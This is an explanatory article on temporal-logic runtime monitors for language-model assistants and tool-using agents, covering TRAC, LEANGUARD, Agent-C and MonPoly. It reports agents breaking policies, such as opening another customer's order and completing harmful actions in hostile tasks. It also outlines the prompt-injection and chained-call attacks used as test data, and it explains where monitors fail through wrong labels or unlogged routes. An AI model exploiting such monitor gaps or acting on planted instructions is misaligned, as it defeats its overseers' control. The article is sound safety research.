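# Can runtime temporal-logic monitoring give formal guarantees about language model behaviour?

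## How a temporal-logic monitor is attached to a language model

Runtime verification checks a system against a precisely stated rule, either while the system runs or from a record of the run. A separate program called a monitor tracks the system's behaviour and checks whether the rule still holds. Engineers use the technique on software and hardware, and usually write the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "The lift doors never open before the car has stopped."

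In the last few years, researchers have begun to attach such monitors to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and to agents, which are language models that also act on other systems by calling tools such as a database query or a payment service. The logic carries over without much trouble, but getting suitable input for it is harder. A lift controller already sends signals such as "doors open", whereas a chat assistant produces paragraphs, and something has to classify each one before a monitor can check their order.

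### Checking one run of a system

In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define the field as covering only techniques that check whether a single run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A run in their sense may be infinite, so the monitor reads the finite part that has happened so far, called the trace, and returns a verdict. It can do this online, while the system is running, or offline, from a recording. For a chat assistant, an online monitor could hold back a message before the user sees it, while an offline monitor would audit the logs.

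Runtime verification grew out of model checking, in which an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a program examines every run the model allows. If no run breaks the rule, the rule is proved for the whole model, which is a stronger result than any monitor can give. But model checking mainly suits systems with a finite number of states, and that number tends to grow too large for any computer to examine them all. The proof also covers only the model, and the real implementation may differ from it. A monitor only checks whether one particular sequence is permitted. This takes less computation and needs no model, so it works on a system whose internals are unknown.

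Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that formal verification before deployment is impractical for language models because they are opaque, behave partly at random and keep receiving updates. A developer has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so in principle the model is fully specified, but that doesn't make it feasible to check every conversation it might hold. An outside observer sees the output and perhaps a few internal signals, such as probabilities.

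Monitoring is more closely related to testing. A tester chooses inputs in advance and compares the outputs with the expected ones, whereas a monitor takes whatever inputs arrive. Leucker and Schallhart describe monitoring as a passive form of testing, and as "testing forever" when the monitor stays in the finished product. A monitor can therefore check conversations that a test suite missed because nobody anticipated them, but its results apply only to the conversations it has checked, so a clean log proves nothing about future ones.

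Developers want temporal-logic monitoring because many of the rules they care about span several turns. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service assistant that must not ship a product until payment has gone through. Kamath and five co-authors (2025), who introduce the Agent-C framework, point to agents that open sensitive data before authenticating the user. Opening a customer's record is a normal part of the agent's job, so a filter that inspects one message or tool call at a time would not flag it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a similar refund policy, where whether a refund is allowed depends on both the call itself and an approval that may have come much earlier in the session.

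Alamdari and colleagues use logic to check the order of events because they found that language models asked to check it from the whole transcript get worse as the events move further apart and the rules multiply. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but they find that its existing guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. This leaves a practical need for checks over longer sequences. They also give their lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of the field's nine principal claims, so runtime monitoring is mature only relative to the other methods.

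### Traces, propositions and operators

A monitor receives a conversation as a list of steps, each represented by a set of labels. The labels come from a fixed vocabulary of atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements about a step, such as "the assistant recommends a specific investment". In the example below, a step is one turn, meaning a single message from the user or the assistant. For an agent, a step would often be a tool call.

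*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, a primer by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, distinguishes the name of an event from what the name denotes. In its example, an event called temperatureLimit may correspond to a sensor detecting 20°C or more. The monitor handles only the name and relies on the equipment between it and the system to detect the event correctly. The gap between the name and what it denotes is small enough to ignore with a thermometer, but it is most of the problem when events must be detected in English sentences.

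Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, builds statements about a trace out of atomic propositions, the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and a few operators for time. Past-time LTL adds operators that look backwards. Each one makes a statement that is true or false at a given step:

| Operator | True at a step when |
|---|---|
| next p | p holds at the following step |
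| eventually p | p holds now or at some later step |
| always p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| previous p | p held at the step just before |
| once p | p holds now or held at some earlier step |
| p since q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that |

Two of the forward operators are enough to define the others. "Eventually p" is "true until p", and "always p" is "not eventually not p". Similarly, "once p" is "true since p". The backward operators mirror the forward ones. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of rules for tool-using agents, uses this symmetry to define "previous", "once" and "since". It stores the history with the newest event first, so "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until".

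Past-time and future-time operators do not mirror each other exactly. The first step has no previous step, so the logician has to choose whether "previous p" counts as true or false there (Bartocci and colleagues describe both versions). Future-time formulas have a worse problem in a live conversation, because they can depend on turns that have not happened yet. "Eventually p" may have no settled value at turn 4, and the monitor then has to return "undecided". A past-time formula always has a definite value, because everything it depends on is already in the record.

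All of these operators count steps rather than minutes, so adding steps to the record can change what "next" and "previous" refer to. Bartocci and colleagues show this with a traffic light rule that red must directly follow green, which fails if the record also contains a pedestrian pressing the button in between. Similarly, if a developer starts to record tool calls as separate steps in a chat log, "the next turn" may no longer be the next message. "Once" and "always" are much less affected by such changes.

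### The investment rule

Suppose a firm runs a chat assistant for savers under this rule: recommend no specific investment until the user has stated a tolerance for risk. Two propositions are enough. Let r hold at a turn where the assistant recommends a specific investment, and let s hold at a turn where the user states a tolerance for risk. The rule becomes

always (r implies once s)

or, in words: at every turn, if the assistant recommends a specific investment, then the user has stated a tolerance for risk at that turn or earlier. It is a stock pattern. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* renders "a before b" as "b implies once a", and *Efficient monitoring of safety properties* presents two algorithms for the whole class of rules that consist of "always" followed by a past-time formula.

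The rule can also be written in a forward-looking form, "not r until s". Leucker and Schallhart use this form for the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its initialisation function. It reads like the English, but it is a slightly different rule because "until" requires s to happen eventually. If a user asks about opening hours and leaves, the conversation never satisfies the rule, even though the assistant recommended nothing. Logicians avoid this problem with a "weak until", which does not require s to happen. The past-time version does not have the problem.

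The formula also misses some problems that matter to a saver. It would allow a recommendation that contradicts the stated tolerance. It would also allow one made after the user had withdrawn the statement, because "once s" stays true forever after the first s. The withdrawal problem is easy to fix by adding a proposition w, "the user withdraws the statement", and writing "always (r implies (not w since s))". Catching contradictory recommendations would require a proposition about whether the recommendation suits the user, which is much harder to label.

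In an example conversation of six turns, the user asks what to do with £20,000 of savings, and the assistant asks when they will need the money. The user replies that they will need it in about ten years and adds, "I'm not much of a gambler". The assistant then names an index fund to buy. The user says they could bear a fall of at most 10 per cent in a year, and the assistant suggests moving half the money into a named bond fund.

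Every turn except turn 3 is easy to label. In turn 3, the user says "I'm not much of a gambler", which could count as a statement of risk tolerance because it shows that the user dislikes risk. On a stricter reading it doesn't count, because it describes temperament and doesn't indicate what loss the user would accept. The table covers both readings.

| Turn | Event | r | s, generous | once s, generous | s, strict | once s, strict |
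|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | question about savings | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | question about timing | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | "not much of a gambler" | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | index fund recommended | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 10 per cent limit stated | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | bond fund recommended | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The assistant never breaks the rule on the generous reading, but on the strict reading it breaks the rule at turn 4, where r holds and "once s" does not. The clear statement at turn 5 comes too late to change this. The formula and the calculation are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of one disputed label.

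### From text to verdict

The path from that conversation to a verdict has several stages, and it helps to follow turn 4 through them.

The first is recording, in which software captures the message and puts it in the right place in the trace. In runtime verification, this software is called the instrumentation, and it also determines how the system and the monitor run together. If the assistant waits for the monitor at every turn, the monitor can act before the message goes out, but this adds some delay. If the two run independently, the user may read the recommendation before the monitor flags it. Recording is mechanical and mostly reliable, but it can miss things. For example, if the user told a human adviser their risk tolerance by telephone last week, the trace contains no s.

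The labeller then turns the recorded text into labels. Alamdari and colleagues define it as a function from the whole history so far to the set of propositions that hold now. The history matters because a message such as "yes, go for that one" is a recommendation only in light of what came before. They allow almost anything as the labeller, including trained classifiers, human feedback and language models themselves. When the facts come from tool calls, ordinary code can assign the labels. Xiao and colleagues use only deterministic tests, such as whether the agent invoked a given tool or whether an argument matches a pattern.

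A deterministic test can still be wrong. Their vocabulary also includes a test for whether the model's output matches a text pattern. It always gives the same answer for the same output, but if a developer used it for r, it would consistently miss recommendations phrased in words that the pattern's author had not foreseen.

The monitor for the investment rule then needs only one bit of memory, which starts at "no" and switches to "yes" at the first turn labelled s. At each turn it updates the bit and then reports a violation if r holds while the bit is still "no". Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, presented an algorithm that generates this sort of code from a past-time formula. The code runs in time proportional to the length of the trace, with a constant that depends on the size of the formula. Xiao and colleagues instead compile each rule into a finite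 automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. TRAC, a system by Alamdari and colleagues, rewrites the formula after every step into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy.

The last step is to respond to the verdict. Strictly speaking, runtime verification covers only detection, but most developers want more than that. Xiao and colleagues' system can block a tool call that would permanently violate a rule. Alamdari and colleagues try gentler measures, such as having the model generate a new answer or adding a reminder of the rule to its instructions. At turn 4, a sensible response would be to hold the message back and have the assistant ask about risk first.

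Of these stages, the monitor's calculation is the exact one. Two correct monitors given the same labels will always agree. The labeller is approximate whenever it works on free text. Classical runtime verification had little need to address this because, as Alamdari and colleagues observe, it assumes that propositions are fully observable and have a well-defined meaning. Their proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct also assumes a perfect labeller.

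Engineers expect few guarantees from the system they are monitoring but a good deal from the monitor itself. Bartocci and colleagues count the monitor as part of the trusted computing base, the components whose correctness everything else relies on. If a language model labels the monitor's input, the trusted base includes a component of the same fallible kind as the system being monitored.

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, uses the word "warrant" for a separate statement of what a verdict guarantees and on what grounds. For a conversation monitor, it is easy to state that the verdict is correct if the labels are correct, but harder to provide the grounds. Whether runtime temporal-logic monitoring can give a formal guarantee about a language model's behaviour, and not just about a list of labels, depends on how much anyone can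 establish about r and s, and on how a wrong answer at a turn like the third affects the verdict.

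## What a correct monitor proves

Once the labels are in place, the monitor only has to calculate the verdict, and there are two standard ways to do it. The monitor can store a small amount of information about the past, or it can keep rewriting the rule as the conversation goes on. The investment rule is simple enough to work through by hand with either method.

### Storing one bit

The past-time monitor stores one bit, and we can prove by induction that this bit always equals "once s". At turn 1 there is no earlier turn, so "once s" is just s. At any later turn, "once s" holds exactly when s holds at that turn or "once s" held at the turn before. So if the bit is correct at one turn, the update makes it correct at the next, and it stays correct throughout the conversation.

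"Since" is updated in a similar way. The formula "p since q" holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p since q" held at the previous turn. The rule that lets users withdraw their statement, "always (r implies (not w since s))", therefore also needs only one bit, which s switches on and w switches off. If one message contains both a withdrawal and a new statement, the bit ends up on. Longer formulas need more bits, but the number depends only on the formula, so the code that Havelund and Roşu generate from past-time formulas needs constant memory. Checking the thousandth turn of a conversation also takes no more computation than checking the sixth.

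On the strict reading of the example conversation, the formula as a whole is false from turn 4 on, because "always" allows no exceptions. But the monitor still evaluates each recommendation separately (the one at turn 6 passes), so an auditor can count violations.

### Rewriting the formula

TRAC, the system by Alamdari and colleagues, uses the other method, called formula progression. To work out what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, the program replaces each atomic proposition with true or false according to the labels and applies a clause for each temporal operator:

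- "next p" becomes p
- "always p" becomes "(p, rewritten) and always p"
- "eventually p" becomes "(p, rewritten) or eventually p"
- "p until q" becomes "(q, rewritten) or ((p, rewritten) and p until q)"

The forward-looking form of the investment rule is "not r until s". If s holds at the current step, the last clause gives "true or ...", which is true. If r holds and s does not, it gives "false or (false and ...)", which is false. If neither holds, it gives "false or (true and (not r until s))", which is the original formula again. Those are the only possible results, and the six turns produce this:

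| Turn | Generous labels | Formula after the turn | Strict labels | Formula after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | not r until s | none | not r until s |
| 2 | none | not r until s | none | not r until s |
| 3 | s | true | none | not r until s |
| 4 | r | true | r | false |
| 5 | s | true | s | false |
| 6 | r | true | r | false |

"True" and "false" rewrite to themselves, so once the formula reaches either one, the result is final. Alamdari and colleagues prefer this method to a compiled automaton partly because people can read the leftover formula. The program can also paste that formula into the model's instructions as a reminder of what is still outstanding, and a developer can add or remove a rule without recompiling anything.

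### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A formula that has not yet become true or false needs a verdict too. The usual answer comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006), who gave LTL three truth values for use on unfinished traces. Take the labels so far, L₁ to Lₜ, and consider every infinite sequence of labels that could follow them:

- the verdict is *satisfied* if the formula is true on every continuation
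- it is *violated* if the formula is false on every continuation
- it is *undecided* if some continuations make the formula true and others make it false

A "violated" verdict is therefore final, because nothing that happens later can repair the breach. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues use "impartiality" to mean that a monitor never revokes a definite verdict, and "anticipation" to mean that it gives the verdict as early as the labels allow. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, shows how to build the smallest possible monitor with both properties from any LTL formula.

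Under this definition, the two forms of the investment rule always receive the same verdict. The "until" form also requires s to happen eventually, but this matters only in an endless conversation that contains neither r nor s. While neither has happened, both forms are undecided, because the next turn could satisfy or violate them. Both are satisfied if s comes first and violated if r comes first.

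The difference returns when the conversation ends. An auditor can then treat the log as a complete finite trace and evaluate the formula on it directly, and the two forms give different results for the user who asked about opening hours and left. This is justified only if the trace really is complete. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues against treating traces as complete in runtime verification generally, because a monitor observes only the beginnings of behaviours that continue. That is right for a payments system that never shuts down. A chat session that the user has closed looks more like a finished trace, although the user may return and continue it.

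### Rules that no trace can break

Alamdari and colleagues introduce rules that span many steps with the example that if a valid invoice arrives, someone must eventually pay it. In LTL this is "always (invoice implies eventually paid)". If ten thousand steps pass after an invoice without a payment, the verdict is still "undecided", because a payment at the next step would satisfy the rule for every invoice so far. The verdict can never be "satisfied" either, because a new invoice could arrive and remain unpaid forever. A monitor for this rule therefore returns "undecided" at every step of every trace, so TRAC could never report a breach of it.

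The leftover formula is more informative than the verdict here. After an unpaid invoice, progression produces "eventually paid, and always (invoice implies eventually paid)", and the extra "eventually paid" shows that a payment is outstanding. An auditor could list such obligations at the end of each month, but the list wouldn't prove that anyone broke a rule.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) sets out the standard terms for these situations. A good prefix is a finite trace that guarantees satisfaction, and a bad prefix is one that guarantees violation. An ugly prefix is one that no continuation can make good or bad. Every finite trace is ugly for the invoice rule. For the investment rule, a conversation with neither r nor s so far is undecided but not ugly, because one more turn may decide it.

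Safety properties are rules of the form "something bad never happens", and they suit monitoring because every violation has a bad prefix. A liveness property has the form "something good eventually happens", meaning that any finite trace can still be extended to satisfy it, so no finite trace can violate it. A monitor can still report that some liveness properties are satisfied. For example, a monitor for "eventually paid", applied to a single invoice, reports success when the payment arrives. The invoice rule applies to all invoices, including future ones, so a monitor can never report that it is satisfied. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) gives "infinitely many times p" as another rule that no monitor can decide.

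Chang, Manna and Pnueli showed in 1992 that any safety property expressible in LTL can be written as "always" followed by a purely past-time formula. A developer who writes only rules of this form, like the investment rule, therefore gives up no safety properties that LTL can express. The form also tends to take less computation to compile, because an automaton for a past-time formula can be exponentially larger than the formula, while the growth for LTL on finite traces in general can be doubly exponential.

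The practical effect of this restriction depends on the rules. Mascle and colleagues report that 44 per cent of the formulas in Bauer and colleagues' experiments are not monitorable under the three-valued definition. That figure describes one experimental collection, and developers' policies for assistants may well differ. Most of the examples so far, such as shipping only after payment or opening data only after authentication, forbid one event before another and are therefore safety properties.

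For the rest, the simplest repair is to add a deadline. "Someone must pay every invoice within 30 steps" is a safety property, and an invoice followed by 30 steps without payment is a bad prefix. The record needs some event after the deadline, such as a clock tick, because a monitor that runs only when an event occurs can't otherwise detect that the deadline has passed. Mascle and colleagues instead propose a version of LTL with five truth values that grade how badly a trace violates a rule, which makes every formula in the collection monitorable. But the gain can be small. For the invoice rule, the weakest grade requires only that, at some step, either no invoice arrives or a payment eventually follows, and almost any log meets that condition immediately.

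### The soundness theorem and its premise

Theorem 4.1 in Alamdari and colleagues' paper is the formal guarantee for TRAC. It assumes a perfect labelling function, which they define as one that assigns all the relevant propositions and no incorrect ones. Under that assumption, the theorem holds for any LTL formula and any finite history of inputs and outputs. If TRAC returns "violated", no extension of that history can satisfy the formula, and if it returns "satisfied", no extension can violate it.

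The proof rests on a fact about a single rewriting step. An infinite trace satisfies a formula exactly when the rest of the trace, from the next step onwards, satisfies the rewritten formula. Write ψ for the original rule, ψₜ for what is left of it after t steps, and σ for any continuation. Applying the fact t times gives

L₁, ..., Lₜ, σ satisfies ψ exactly when σ satisfies ψₜ.

If ψₜ is "false", no σ satisfies it, so no continuation of the labels can satisfy the rule. If ψₜ is "true", every continuation satisfies the rule.

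Alamdari and colleagues' proof sketch is shorter and cites a theorem on progression by Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* says that Bauer and Falcone claimed without proof that progression gives the same verdicts as the three-valued definition. The missing proof doesn't affect Theorem 4.1, because soundness requires only that the violations and satisfactions TRAC reports are correct, and the argument above shows that they are. Identical verdicts would also require TRAC to report every violation and satisfaction that the labels already settle.

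TRAC can miss verdicts. For example, "eventually q, or always not q" is true of every trace, but as long as q doesn't occur, progression leaves each half unchanged, so the program keeps reporting "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and quote Bauer and Falcone's view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. The problem does not arise for the investment rule, since the table above shows its formula becoming true or false as soon as the labels determine the verdict.

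The derivation is only about labels. The premise of perfect labelling is needed only afterwards, to apply the conclusion to the conversation. Without that premise, a "violated" verdict from TRAC still means that no continuation of *this sequence of labels* can satisfy the formula. This holds for any labeller, even one that tosses a coin at every turn or one that never assigns a label. With a labeller that never assigns a label, the investment rule would stay undecided however many reckless recommendations the conversation contained.

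The same point holds when two sensible labellers disagree about turn 3, one reading it strictly and the other generously. TRAC returns "satisfied" for one set of labels and "violated" for the other, and each verdict is correct for its labels. The theorem does not establish which verdict describes the conversation.

If the labeller is right only 99 per cent of the time, the theorem's premise is false, and the theorem supports no conclusion about the conversation, not even a probabilistic one. Alamdari and colleagues separately measure how well TRAC performs with language models as labellers, and they list labelling errors among its limitations.

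Theorem 4.1 covers only the basic algorithm, which may not be the one a developer runs. In that algorithm a verdict is permanent, so a single mistaken label can fix it for the rest of the session. Alamdari and colleagues therefore provide a variant that restores the original formula after every definite verdict and continues monitoring. This reset changes what a verdict means. On the generous labels, the variant would report "satisfied" at turn 3, restore "not r until s", and then report a violation at turn 4, because it no longer has a record of the user's statement. A developer can avoid this by redefining s as "the user has stated a tolerance by now", which stays true once it is true. But then the labeller has to keep track of the past, and the proof doesn't cover that work.

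### A proof that a machine has checked

Theorem 4.1 is proved on paper for an algorithm on paper, so a programmer could still make a mistake when coding the algorithm. *LEANGUARD* removes most of that risk. Its policies and evaluator are written in Lean 4, a language for both software and mathematical proofs, and a small trusted core of Lean checks every step of each proof. The proofs are about the same evaluator code that decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

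The developers defined the policy language's meaning separately from the evaluator, using LeanLTL, an existing Lean library for temporal logic. Their central theorem states that, for every formula, every interpretation of the atomic propositions and every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the formula in LeanLTL. A script rejects any exported theorem that relies on a nonstandard axiom or on "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof in Lean.

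This result is stronger than TRAC's in one respect. "Exactly when" covers both directions, so the evaluator never misses a verdict that the logic supports. Past-time operators make this easier, since every formula already has a definite value. The developers then extend the theorem from single formulas to the complete decision to allow or deny a call, including what happens when data is missing. The handling of missing data matters for rules that contain "not". In "not w since s", an evaluator might treat missing data about w as "no withdrawal" and let the recommendation through. The system keeps errors separate from false values and denies the call if any relevant part of the evaluation fails.

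This protection doesn't help against a wrong label, however, because a wrong label causes no error. The theorem holds for every interpretation of the atoms, so it doesn't show that any particular interpretation is right. The same proof works whether s means "the user has stated a tolerance for risk" or "the message contains the letter e". With the second meaning, the monitor would approve nearly every recommendation, and Lean would still accept the proof.

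The developers say their guarantee assumes that every tool call with consequences goes through the monitor, and that the adapter, the code that supplies facts about the outside world, reports them faithfully. Their theorem establishes that a call needing confirmation goes ahead only if an unused confirmation is on record. The guarantee does not cover turning free-form dialogue into a record of the customer's consent. In one set of experiments, a separate call to a language model produced the confirmations by reading the visible dialogue and other data, and the developers note that its errors could create false evidence of consent. The proof would remain valid in such a case even though the customer had not agreed.

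### What the verdict at turn 4 guarantees

For the strict labels, the guarantee is that if turn 4 is labelled r and none of turns 1 to 4 is labelled s, the formula "always (r implies once s)" is false and no later turn can make it true. A short proof establishes this.

The firm wants to know whether the assistant recommended an investment too early. To show that it did, someone has to establish five facts about the text: that the message at turn 4 recommends a specific investment, and that none of the first four messages states a tolerance for risk. If the labels for those facts are correct, the verdict is guaranteed to be correct. The labeller doesn't have to be perfect, because the labels at turns 5 and 6 don't affect the verdict. The guarantee covers only this conversation, and only the rule as the formula expresses it, which may differ from the policy the firm had in mind.

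TRAC saves a record with each verdict, called a witness, so that a reviewer can see how TRAC reached it. It adds a step to the witness only when the formula changes. If each message were its own step, the witness for the strict run would contain only turn 4, since the formula stayed the same through turns 1 to 3. (TRAC actually pairs each user message with the reply, so the witness also includes turn 3, but a remark one exchange earlier would be missing.) To check the premise, a reviewer therefore has to search the full transcript for any s that the labeller missed.

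## Monitors that read only tool calls and other recorded events

When an agent issues a refund, it writes a structured request that names the tool "refund" and gives an order number, such as 8123. The ordinary software that parses and carries out the request can also log it. The labeller for the proposition "the agent called refund with order number 8123" is then a few lines of code that read the name and number from the log, with no need to interpret natural language.

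The verdict still depends on correct labels, but here a developer can help ensure they are correct with the methods engineers use for any small program. Reviewers can read the logging code, testers can feed it malformed requests, and access controls can stop other programs from writing to the log. Errors can still occur, for example if a second route to the payment system bypasses the log. But that is a specific bug, and once someone fixes it, the fix holds however customers phrase their requests.

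### What the log has to contain

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a log is sufficient to check a rule. The rule must give the same answer for any two histories that look the same to the monitor. Otherwise, no monitor that reads the log can always be right, whatever logic it uses. For example, if the log records approvals without order numbers, an approval of order 8123 looks the same as an approval of order 9000, so no monitor can enforce "refund only approved orders" from that log. Filtering the log can also cause errors. If a rule accepts any approval among the last six events, and a developer removes diagnostic messages from the monitor's input, the monitor may accept approvals that were originally too old to count.

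Preventing a breach takes more than detecting one. Ferrando's proof of prevention assumes that every action passes through a checkpoint that can hold it, that checks and actions happen one at a time, that the monitor rejects every action that would break the rule, and that a rejection or a crash stops the action. Under those assumptions, the completed actions never break the rule. The proof is by induction. The empty history satisfies the rule, and each action the checkpoint releases keeps the rule satisfied.

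The result concerns completed actions, so attempted actions need separate treatment. If the agent requests an unapproved refund and the checkpoint blocks it, the attempt should be recorded in the audit log. But a monitor that counts the attempt as a permanent violation might block every later refund, including approved ones. To avoid this, the checkpoint has to evaluate each new request against the approvals and completed actions so far.

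At such a checkpoint, Xiao and colleagues' rules can refer to the caller's permissions, the number of calls so far and the numeric value of an argument as well as the tool name, so a rule can also cap the amount of a refund. Each rule pairs a guarantee about the agent with an assumption about its surroundings, such as that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The monitor reports a failed assumption separately from a breach by the agent.

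### How Agent-C blocks a call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed Agent-C to stop forbidden calls while the model is still generating them. Its rule language has five basic forms, where P and Q are tools:

- Before: if the agent calls P, it must have called Q earlier
- After: if the agent calls P, it must call Q later
- Seq: the trace must contain a call of P followed by a call of Q
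- Forall: every call of P must meet a condition
- Exists: at least one call of P must meet a condition

"Before" has the same form as the investment rule, "always (P implies once Q)", except that Q must come strictly earlier. The rules can also refer to arguments, the outputs of earlier calls and the current state of a database, which Agent-C reads through small query functions supplied by the tools' developers. For example, the rule for opening a retail order requires an earlier successful lookup of the customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. The second requirement guards against a failure seen in one test with AgentSpec, a competing rule system, where the agent authenticated a customer correctly and then tried to open someone else's order.

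When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and passes the result to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true together. Agent-C allows the call if at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. Otherwise, the call would create a bad prefix, and Agent-C discards it. The algorithm releases a call only after Z3 confirms that such a continuation exists, so if Z3 runs out of time, the customer loses some service but Agent-C doesn't allow a call that breaks the rules.

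Agent-C replaces the discarded call differently depending on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, it controls the generation of first the tool name and then each argument. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the solver rejects the finished call, Agent-C goes back to the tool name and has the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C waits for the whole call and prompts the model again if the call fails. Xiao and colleagues describe Agent-C as relying on token-level control of the model, but the version for commercial models doesn't use it. After a set number of failures, Agent-C makes a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

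In one retail task, a customer gave an order number and asked for an exchange. The model immediately tried to open the order, and Agent-C rejected the call. The model then looked up the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange.

The program handles "after" rules differently because it cannot block a call that was never made. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, an open file is acceptable while the session continues. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks whether the trace may stop there. If it may not, the session ends in an error state. The theorem about whole sessions covers only those that end normally.

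Kamath and colleagues also prove that if the trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the trace extended with that call complies too. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime and that the query functions report the data correctly, both of which engineers know how to check.

### What 100 per cent conformance measures

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. Each setting has a written policy, and a language model plays the customer. They added 34 tasks, 17 per setting, in which the customer seeks something the policy forbids, such as a refund to the wrong account. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, with DynaGuard (a language model that judges compliance from the English policy) and with no guardrail. The table gives results for the ordinary retail tasks, averaged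 over three trials.

| Agent | Guardrail | Conformance, % | Utility, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 |

Agent-C also scored 100 per cent with every other model and in every other setting, including the hostile tasks. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 13 of the 17 hostile retail tasks and completed the harmful action in five.

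But conformance here is narrower than following the policy. Kamath and colleagues measure it from the trace of a finished run, which contains only tool calls, their results and facts from the database. Agent-C had already rejected every call that would break its encoding of the policy, so a score of 100 per cent follows almost directly from the theorem. A lower score would have indicated a programming error or a mismatch between the rules and the scoring. The harm score of zero adds little, because the paper's table of metrics counts a run as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy.

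Utility is more informative, since τ-bench has its own test of whether the agent completed the task. Utility could easily have fallen, as it did with DynaGuard, which blocked many legitimate calls. But part of the gain comes from the definition of utility, which counts a completed task only if the agent also conformed. Qwen3-32B without a guardrail therefore could not have scored above 37.7 per cent. On the airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec scored slightly higher than Agent-C (38.7 against 35.8 per cent).

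The encoding can also depart from the policy. The retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues call the printed rule a faithful translation, but it accepts any payment name that contains the text "gift_card", whether or not the customer has such a card. The refund tool or another rule may well catch an invented card.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the English policy, and Qwen3-8B's results on the ordinary retail tasks exactly matched those with hand-written rules. But the hand-written rule for opening a customer's profile requires the profile to belong to the customer whom the agent looked up, while the generated rule, as printed, requires only that some lookup by email succeeded. Scores on ordinary tasks would not reveal this difference unless an agent tried to open the wrong profile.

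A developer can also use such rules to warn the model or to score finished traces, then use the scores as a reward in further training. Training may make breaches rarer, but it doesn't rule them out, so the guarantee still comes from the check before each call.

### MonPoly on recorded attacks

Agent-C's rules were written for two known sets of tools. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tried generic rules on attacks that other researchers had recorded. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic with time limits and with variables that let a rule apply to "every payee p". Their program converted each recorded run into a stream of events for MonPoly to read, and they ran no agent.

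Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Another 483 came from STAC, whose attacks chain together tool calls that look harmless until the last one. Five rules covered deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and operating devices. Each had the form "always (risky action implies once approved)".

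The rules fired on 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks and on 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks against GPT-4o. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent. In the banking tasks they caught 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but fired on 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely move money. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could sort runs for human review but should not block calls. A firing also does not show that blocking would have worked, because nobody observed how the agent would have reacted.

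The temporal part of these rules had almost no effect. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains a recorded approval, so "once approved" was never true and each rule reduced to "never do this". Better logging would not help, because AgentDojo gives the user one message at the start and no later turn in which to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues contrast this with τ-bench, where in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission in words before the agent changes the database.

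A version of the money rule that makes more use of the history fires only if the agent sends money to a payee who has not appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. In the banking tasks, this change reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs (44 to 24 per cent), but it also lowered detection from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. A similar rule for email recipients gave a smaller improvement. Both rules also reduced false alarms in results pooled from many models.

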